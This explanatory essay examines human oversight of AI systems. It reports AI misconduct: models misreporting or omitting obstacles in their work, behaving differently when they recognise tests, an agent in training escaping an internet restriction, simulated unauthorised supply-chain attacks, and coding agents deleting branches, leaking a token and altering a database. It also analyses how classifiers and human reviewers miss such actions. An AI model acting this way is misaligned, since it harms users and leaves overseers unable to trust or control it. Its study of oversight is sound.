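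The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite pattern on a different task. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. Differences in tasks and safeguards may explain the conflicting results, so the institute's finding does not prove OpenAI's test wrong. But an overseer who saw only the fall from 48% to 0% would have had too favourable a picture of the model.

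The decision came after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Mint reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and the press reports do not establish whether the incident made OpenAI stricter about GPT-6.1.

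### What followed

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had resumed training its most capable systems by then after cutting off their internet access.

The new model did not clearly solve the problem with honest reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work. The fault in GPT-6.2 may be much smaller. But OpenAI's explanation in September gave no scores or passing mark, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or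 whether the company relaxed the standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its scores overstate how well it behaves. thezvi therefore thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion depends on how much the model's awareness changed its behaviour, which the scores don't measure.

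OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 fits one of the promises it made after the GPT-4o episode. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. In 2026, poor results on such tests apparently helped block GPT-6.1. OpenAI had also promised to act on human doubts when the numbers looked good, but this decision did not test that promise because the reported numbers were bad.

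### When doubts should block a release

The case for letting testers' doubts block a release is that people can notice faults nobody has thought to measure. Good test results are a reason to dismiss a doubt only if the tests could have detected the suspected fault.

In this invented example, 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault that the standard tests miss. Testers feel uneasy about 60 of these faulty updates and 180 of the 900 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has a 60/240 = 25% chance of being faulty. Blocking it is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than three times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

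Now suppose the fault is sycophancy, and users in a trial approve 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the sound ones. Of the updates that made testers uneasy, 54 faulty ones and 108 sound ones pass the trial, so the chance of a fault rises from 25% to 33%. OpenAI treated users' approval as a reason to set aside the testers' doubts, but with sycophancy, approval could have been a reason to take those doubts more seriously.

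Blocking the GPT-4o update would also have done little harm, since people could have kept using the previous version. Blocking an update does more harm when the update corrects dangerous medical advice or closes a security hole.

The main argument against such a veto is that one success does not show that testers' feelings are reliable. OpenAI wrote about these doubts because the release went wrong, and it did not report in that account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sound updates and 60% of faulty ones, their unease does not help identify the faulty ones.

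A feeling is also hard to check or dispute. A tester may just dislike a new style, and a manager who wants to stop a rival team's project could raise a vague concern to hide that motive. Developers who hear only that a model feels off do not know what to fix. A rule that any doubt blocks a release would be as unworkable as Amsterdam's demand for certainty that its model did not discriminate.

A company could instead hold an update briefly when testers have doubts. The testers would save the conversations that worried them, and other people would compare the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If a pattern appeared, staff could turn it into a test and block the update until it passed. If not, a named person would decide whether to release the update and write down the reasons. Suppose releasing a faulty update is 20 times as bad as a week's delay. A week's hold is then worthwhile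 if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing such a release, so the company needs much less evidence to justify it than to refuse the update indefinitely.

The company should also record testers' doubts before they see the test results, and compare them with what happens after release. As in Allegheny County, these records would be incomplete, because nobody finds out what a blocked update would have done. The company could partly fill this gap by occasionally giving testers a deliberately sycophantic version among ordinary ones. It could then judge how much weight to give their doubts by how often they catch the sycophantic version and how often they wrongly veto an ordinary one.

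## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

OpenAI's staff made one decision about a whole model, but a developer who uses a coding agent may have to decide on dozens or hundreds of individual actions a day. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can also run commands, change files and connect to other services from the developer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the developer a case veto. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a test of how well people use this veto, in which only 143 of 1,053 people refused a clearly dangerous command.

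### How the prompts work

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it prompts the developer before it runs a command or changes a file, and waits for an answer. Anthropic's documentation, *permission modes*, explains how to switch to other modes. In plan mode, the agent proposes an approach before it starts work, and bypass mode removes the prompts. Developers can also write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt.

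The prompts guard against mistakes that agents have already made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company in which the agent took initiative that the user had not intended. The agent deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

Developers often can't tell much from a prompt about what an action will do. Most prompts show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If the command is `python3 setup.py`, approving it runs whatever that script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically.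 In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports had both problems). The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they cannot show how often prompts prevented it.

### The swapped prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The agent never ran the command.

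Anthropic also gave these commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Auto mode uses this classifier in place of most prompts. The table shows how often the testers and the classifier agreed. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells that count disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
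|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

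Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Someone who refuses one command in 20 at random will catch 5% of the dangerous ones, so testers late in a session may have done no better than chance. Without the refusal rate for safe commands, it is also impossible to tell whether tired testers had become worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse anything.

### What the person adds to the classifier

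In this experiment, having a person check every command as well as the classifier would have added almost nothing. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those, or 5%. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

If the two checks had been independent, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands, or about 16, and the total would have been 90.5%. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance if each tester's case counts as a separate trial. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. An organisation that calculates the safety of two checks by multiplying their miss rates will overestimate it if the same cases are hard for both.

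Even if the checks had been independent, the people would have added only 1.5 percentage points, because they caught so little. A reviewer who caught half of the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the total to 94.5%. As with the Spanish judges, the value of a second checker depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches.

### Reasons for caution

Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company benefits if its agents can work longer without interruption. The testers were also working on an artificial project, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer might be more careful with a year of their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can look much more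 ordinary.

Anthropic supports the experiment with figures from actual use. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click reflexively. As with the Spanish danger scores, this is weak evidence, because even a perfect overseer would approve almost everything if few prompts were dangerous. The rejected plans show that people using the same product do sometimes disagree with it, but a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, so not every rejection means that the user caught a problem.

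Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so those developers had given up the veto before the agent proposed its first action.

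Anthropic also compared harm in real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. This rating is a moral metric. A 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

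Users chose their own mode, so those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and including all sessions could reverse the result. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making manual approval look slightly safer. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but cannot establish by itself that the classifier prevents more harm.

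### Testing any veto with seeded errors

The swapped command was a seeded error, and an organisation can test almost any case veto in the same way. A hospital could show its doctors a recommendation it knows is wrong, and a welfare office could plant a faulty flag in a caseworker's queue, as long as someone stops the error before it affects a patient or applicant.

The result is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of tests. If overseers catch a share p of n seeded errors, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

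p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The interval for 143 catches in 1,053 tests is about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the low catch rate. The interval does not account for the artificial project or the choice of commands, which are larger sources of doubt.

The formula gives an interval of zero width when the overseer misses nothing, so a perfect result needs a different calculation. If the true miss rate were 1%, an overseer would get through 300 tests without a miss 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. No misses in 300 tests therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 1%. In general, the upper limit after n tests without a miss is about 3/n, so 30 tests support only a miss rate below 10%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

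Pooling reviewers' test results hides differences between them. If ten reviewers each pass 30 tests without a miss, their office can claim an average miss rate below 1% but can claim only that each reviewer's rate is below 10%.

Seeded errors also need to be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who see a seeded error every hour will learn to expect them. This makes testing slow. If one case in 200 contains a seeded error, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day needs 600 working days to complete 300 tests, and ten reviewers need 60.

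The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. A reviewer who always spots a command to erase a disk may still approve a small change that exposes customers' records. Testers should also plant some unusual but harmless proposals to measure false vetoes. They should report results by severity, because the value of a veto depends on how much harm it stops and how much good it blocks, not just on how many errors the reviewer catches.

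Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests, which they call "canaries", and suggest that reviewers who miss one should take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers whose pay depends on the results have a reason to learn to recognise canaries.

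### What developers do instead of reading every prompt

Developers often review a coding agent's code much more carefully than its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace checking actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

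Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The results are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers.

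For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. To save time, they treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. Many also trusted the agent most when they were working in an unfamiliar language or with an unfamiliar library, where they were least able to catch its mistakes.

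The reliance on plans changes how the 39% rejection rate should be read. Rejecting a bad plan can prevent many bad actions at once, but approving a good plan protects the developer only if the agent follows it. In the incidents at Anthropic, the agent went beyond what the user had approved.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a developer wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A tool that learns from a tired developer's approvals to stop asking would treat them as permanent permission. Salerno and colleagues also want a refusal to carry more information, so that a developer can rule out a whole approach without refusing each variation.

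### Minutes per case

Even an attentive reviewer can check only so many requests. Suppose a team's agents make 600 requests a day and a reviewer has six hours to check them. If a careful check takes three minutes, the reviewer can carefully check 120 requests, or one in five. Suppose also that a careful check catches 80% of harmful requests and a glance catches 10%.

| How the team reviews 600 requests | Harmful requests caught |
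|---|---|
| One reviewer spends 36 seconds on each | 10% |
| One reviewer checks a random 120 carefully and approves the rest | 16% |
| One reviewer carefully checks the riskiest 120, which include 90% of the harmful ones | 72% |
| Five reviewers check all 600 carefully | 80% |

One reviewer who checks the right cases provides most of the benefit of five. But the 72% catch rate depends on sorting the requests accurately by risk. If the 120 requests that look riskiest include only 40% of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches 32% of the harmful requests, and the team may not notice because every case on the reviewer's list gets a thorough check.

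The same reviewer falls behind if the team doubles its agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed long before any failure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A company that promises human approval of every action should therefore be able to say how many minutes each approval gets.

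### Fewer prompts, chosen by stakes and reversibility

An obvious remedy is to require a person's approval only for actions that could do serious and lasting damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. The gate blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

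Whether an approval prompt is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how easily the damage can be repaired. Suppose a prompt takes a minute of the developer's time, and one action in 1,000 goes badly wrong. If the mistake destroys two weeks of work, or 4,800 minutes, the expected loss is 4.8 minutes per action. A reviewer who catches half of these mistakes saves 2.4 minutes per prompt. One who catches 13.6% saves only about 40 seconds, less time than the prompt takes. If a backup can restore the work in half an hour, the expected loss is about two seconds per action, so even a reviewer who catches every mistake would not justify the prompt. A good backup can therefore save more time than a prompt, but it doesn't help if the agent publishes a password or a customer's medical record.

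Developers seem to want this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they wanted agents that stay within set limits, show what they are doing or make their actions easy to undo. In the same survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of changes were less likely to approve several types of risky action, perhaps because it gave them something concrete to check.

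Cutting the number of prompts does not guarantee better decisions about the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those an AI model referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

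| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, with prompts where a rule said "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model sorted the actions almost as well as possible, removing eight harmless prompts and sending all seven excessive actions to people for approval. People still did not refuse more of the actions they saw. But there were only 18 actions, too few for anyone to become as tired as they would be by a fiftieth prompt, when fewer interruptions should help most.

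The people who wrote rules put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan did not assign all participants at random, so this comparison is less reliable. Even so, designers can't assume that a rule sets a firm limit, because only "never" guarantees a refusal and people rarely chose it.

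### How overseers lose their skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice the people supervising it get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer".

Better automation makes the problem worse because developers see dangerous prompts less often. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer reviews 50 a day, they will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days. If a classifier first removes 89% of the dangerous prompts and the developer still reviews 50 a day, they will see one about every 180 working days. Someone who sees a dangerous prompt once every eight or nine months gets almost no practice at recognising one, and has good reason to expect the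 next prompt to be safe.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already felt distant from code they had not written. One struggled even to change a font size, because they first had to work out how the agent's code was organised. Another had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and admitted they were not qualified to judge it. These examples show developers overseeing work they do not fully understand, but they do not show that the developers' skills had declined. Researchers would have to test the same people over time to measure a decline. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research from several fields, but much of their evidence about agents comes from self-reports and early studies.

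Their remedies include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it going ahead. A developer with a deadline does benefit, since every refusal delays the developer's own work.

Weak oversight can also change the agent's behavior if a company trains it on users' approvals. Tired users would then reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agent could learn to produce work that people approve without checking, much as GPT-4o learned to give answers that got a thumbs-up from users.

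### Replacing the person with an AI reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most paying users in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A classifier checks riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to deciding which actions to approve.

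An AI reviewer does not get tired, but it still makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. When it missed a case, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better danger score would not fix this, because whether a command is harmful depends on whether the user wants it.

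Other AI reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five models on recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, with the evidence always visible. The models caught almost every error. But as the accompanying account of the work grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most suspicious model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two more advanced models barely changed. A company that measured only the catch rate would have rated all five models as excellent, so AI reviewers need to be tested for false vetoes as much as human reviewers do.

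An AI reviewer also makes the same mistake everywhere. If one developer in ten would spot a type of dangerous command, some of the teams that encounter it will catch it and can warn the others. If a classifier misses that type of command, every team that relies on the classifier alone is exposed, and nobody sees a prompt. Even when the case veto is automated, whoever holds the system veto still has to look for such misses across many sessions, decide which harms the classifier should block, and answer for the damage when it fails.

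Anthropic still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice is consistent with its experiment if people who set aside time for one important change review it more carefully than testers clicking through a long session. But the experiment did not test that kind of review, and even early in a session people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. A company that follows the advice should test its high-stakes reviews with a few planted errors before relying on them.

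## Human oversight as a duty under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, whereas Anthropic can only advise developers to review an agent's riskiest actions. The main rule, Article 14, binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a police force. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after the Act's first amendments. Those amendments postponed both duties, so neither applies before December 2027.

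### Which systems the duty covers

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, and Annex III lists these purposes in areas including employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

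A hiring tool, a credit score or a welfare fraud model like Amsterdam's would probably be on the list. Ordinary software development is not on it, so Article 14 does not normally apply when a developer approves a coding agent's actions. VioGén's purpose is on the list, but the Act covers only what it defines as an AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the German company SCHUFA's credit score meets that definition, and VioGén's fixed formula could raise the same question. A simple formula can fall outside the Act even when it does as much harm as a complicated model.

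Providers can also exempt a system on the Annex III list if they judge that it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a tool that is only meant to support them. The safeguards in Article 14 do not apply to an exempted tool, and no authority checks the provider's judgement beforehand. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile people, so the law should still cover many individual risk scores.

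### What providers must make possible

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify some for the deployer to put in place, or both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and they must allow for foreseeable misuse. The table paraphrases what the overseer must be able to do, with invented examples for a system that ranks job applicants.

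| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and notice if those applicants' scores suddenly fall |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that reviewers tend to accept the top of the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80" means an 80% chance of doing well or a rank above 80% of applicants |
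| Ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Interview someone whom the system ranked last |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | Stop the ranking without sending automatic rejections to half the applicants |

The fourth ability is a case veto, and the fifth can serve as a system veto. Providers must enable all five only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much oversight each system needs.

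None of the five abilities guarantees that the system's metric measures the right thing. Other articles regulate data, accuracy and risk management. But a surgeon could have all five abilities and still accept a liver offer without knowing that the ranking did not count the decades of life a younger patient might have gained.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm 4%. The second check also loses some correct matches. If each checker confirms 90% of these, both will confirm 81%.

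The benefit depends on how independently the two people check. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and wrongly agrees with it 60% of the time, 12 of the 100 false matches get through. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review from parallel review, in which neither person knows the other's judgement. The word "separately" in Article 14 fits parallel review better, but the article does not specify how to arrange it.

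EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception could remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The organisation therefore has a duty as well as the power to use its system veto in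 such cases.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must describe who may be harmed, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, but the article does not require the authority's approval to use the system.

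### New dates and missing standards

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for those duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the dates for both groups.

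| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Certain systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and providers who follow one are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023. Three years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) said that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

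In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the final version is due by August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum lists further guidance due that year on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. None of this guidance is specifically about Article 14, so providers may have to decide for themselves what makes oversight effective.

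The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system originally had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under a separate duty, high-risk systems must still have competent, trained overseers.

### Awareness of automation bias or less of it

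Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. It does not explicitly require anyone to reduce the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. They fear that providers will treat the duty as just giving notice.

Suppose two providers have overseers who catch 20% of wrong recommendations. The first provider adds an on-screen warning about automation bias, and the catch rate stays at 20%. The second shows the contradicting evidence beside each recommendation, without mentioning bias, and the catch rate rises to 60%. Read alone, the Act's wording on awareness favours the first provider, even though only the second has made anyone safer.

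Awareness of automation bias may also help with only one kind of error. In Skitka's experiments, teaching students about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Laux and Ruschemeier base their answer on the word "effectively". They argue that if the law requires effective oversight, measures must succeed in making people aware of the bias, and where awareness does not help, providers and deployers must use methods that research shows reduce it. A provider could reply that the article requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and that a provider cannot guarantee how a tired employee will use a well-designed screen.

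That reply has some merit, because the text is about what the design makes possible. But it would not protect the first provider in the example. If trained, rested people using its screen still miss 80% of wrong recommendations, the provider has little basis for claiming that they can oversee the system effectively. The reply is stronger when people do well in realistic tests and fail only in an understaffed office.

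The law's division of responsibility also does not match the causes of automation bias. Providers control the interface and instructions, while deployers control workload, training, accountability and the atmosphere at work. Tiredness and conscientiousness vary from person to person, though deployers can influence tiredness through working hours. Yet only the article on providers' duties mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the deployer's duty to supply competent, trained and supported overseers should include tackling the causes the deployer controls. This is a plausible reading of the Act, but no explicit rule requires it.

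A duty aimed at one bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider worried about penalties might fill the screen with warnings that the system may be unreliable, and overseers might then reject good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people it serves. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the standards to refer to current research on all relevant biases, including people's tendency to distrust algorithms that outperform them. They admit that the research is unsettled and that industry interests may capture standard-setting.

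### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision.

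The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a debt. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the rules because the bank had refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

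Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can satisfy the AI Act's rules on awareness and competent overseers and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. A person with full power to depart from the score may in practice always follow it. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's advice, though it does not offer its paper as a legal interpretation.

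As with VioGén, frequent agreement with a score does not prove that staff based their decisions on it. A better test is to compare people just above and below a cut-off. Suppose a bank's staff approve 92% of applicants who score between 600 and 604 but only 8% of those between 595 and 599. If the two groups have similar incomes and debts, the difference is strong evidence that staff are deciding by the cut-off. If approvals rise gradually with the score, staff may be weighing it against other facts, though they could also be following it in smaller steps.

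The Court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Such an explanation can help a person show what role a score played, even if an employee signed the refusal.

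### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these rules require. In his view, the promise of a human check then makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable, and lets the agencies and companies behind it shift responsibility to the staff who use it.

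IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the first part of this argument. According to the EDPS, it sometimes recommended unsafe treatments, and its makers had assumed that doctors would catch the errors. Many doctors had too little time or understood the system too poorly to challenge it. A company that counts on such checks has less reason to fix its product before selling it.

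The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", because the operator protects the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that American investigators also faulted Uber's design, which did too little to detect a distracted driver. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the tedious job of monitoring a car that seldom required her to intervene.

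The AI Act partly addresses this concern by placing its oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than the individual overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it punishable to fail to enable awareness of automation bias, and the Act's fines for such breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not stop an employer from blaming or dismissing the person who approved a bad decision.

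Green would replace routine trust in overseers with institutional review before adoption. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine the justification and evidence and a democratic process had approved them. The Act's fundamental rights assessment partly overlaps with this review, but the agency writes the assessment itself and only has to notify the authority. Amsterdam's Participation Council reviewed Smart Check in advance but had no power to stop the pilot.

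Prior approval takes time, and an agency may meanwhile keep using a worse human process that nobody has had to justify. Reviewers also cannot foresee every fault, as Amsterdam found when the bias in its live pilot differed from the bias in its tests. The EDPS therefore recommends institutional review in addition to human oversight. It would ban systems that violate fundamental rights, and thinks employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment instead of appointing someone to supervise it.

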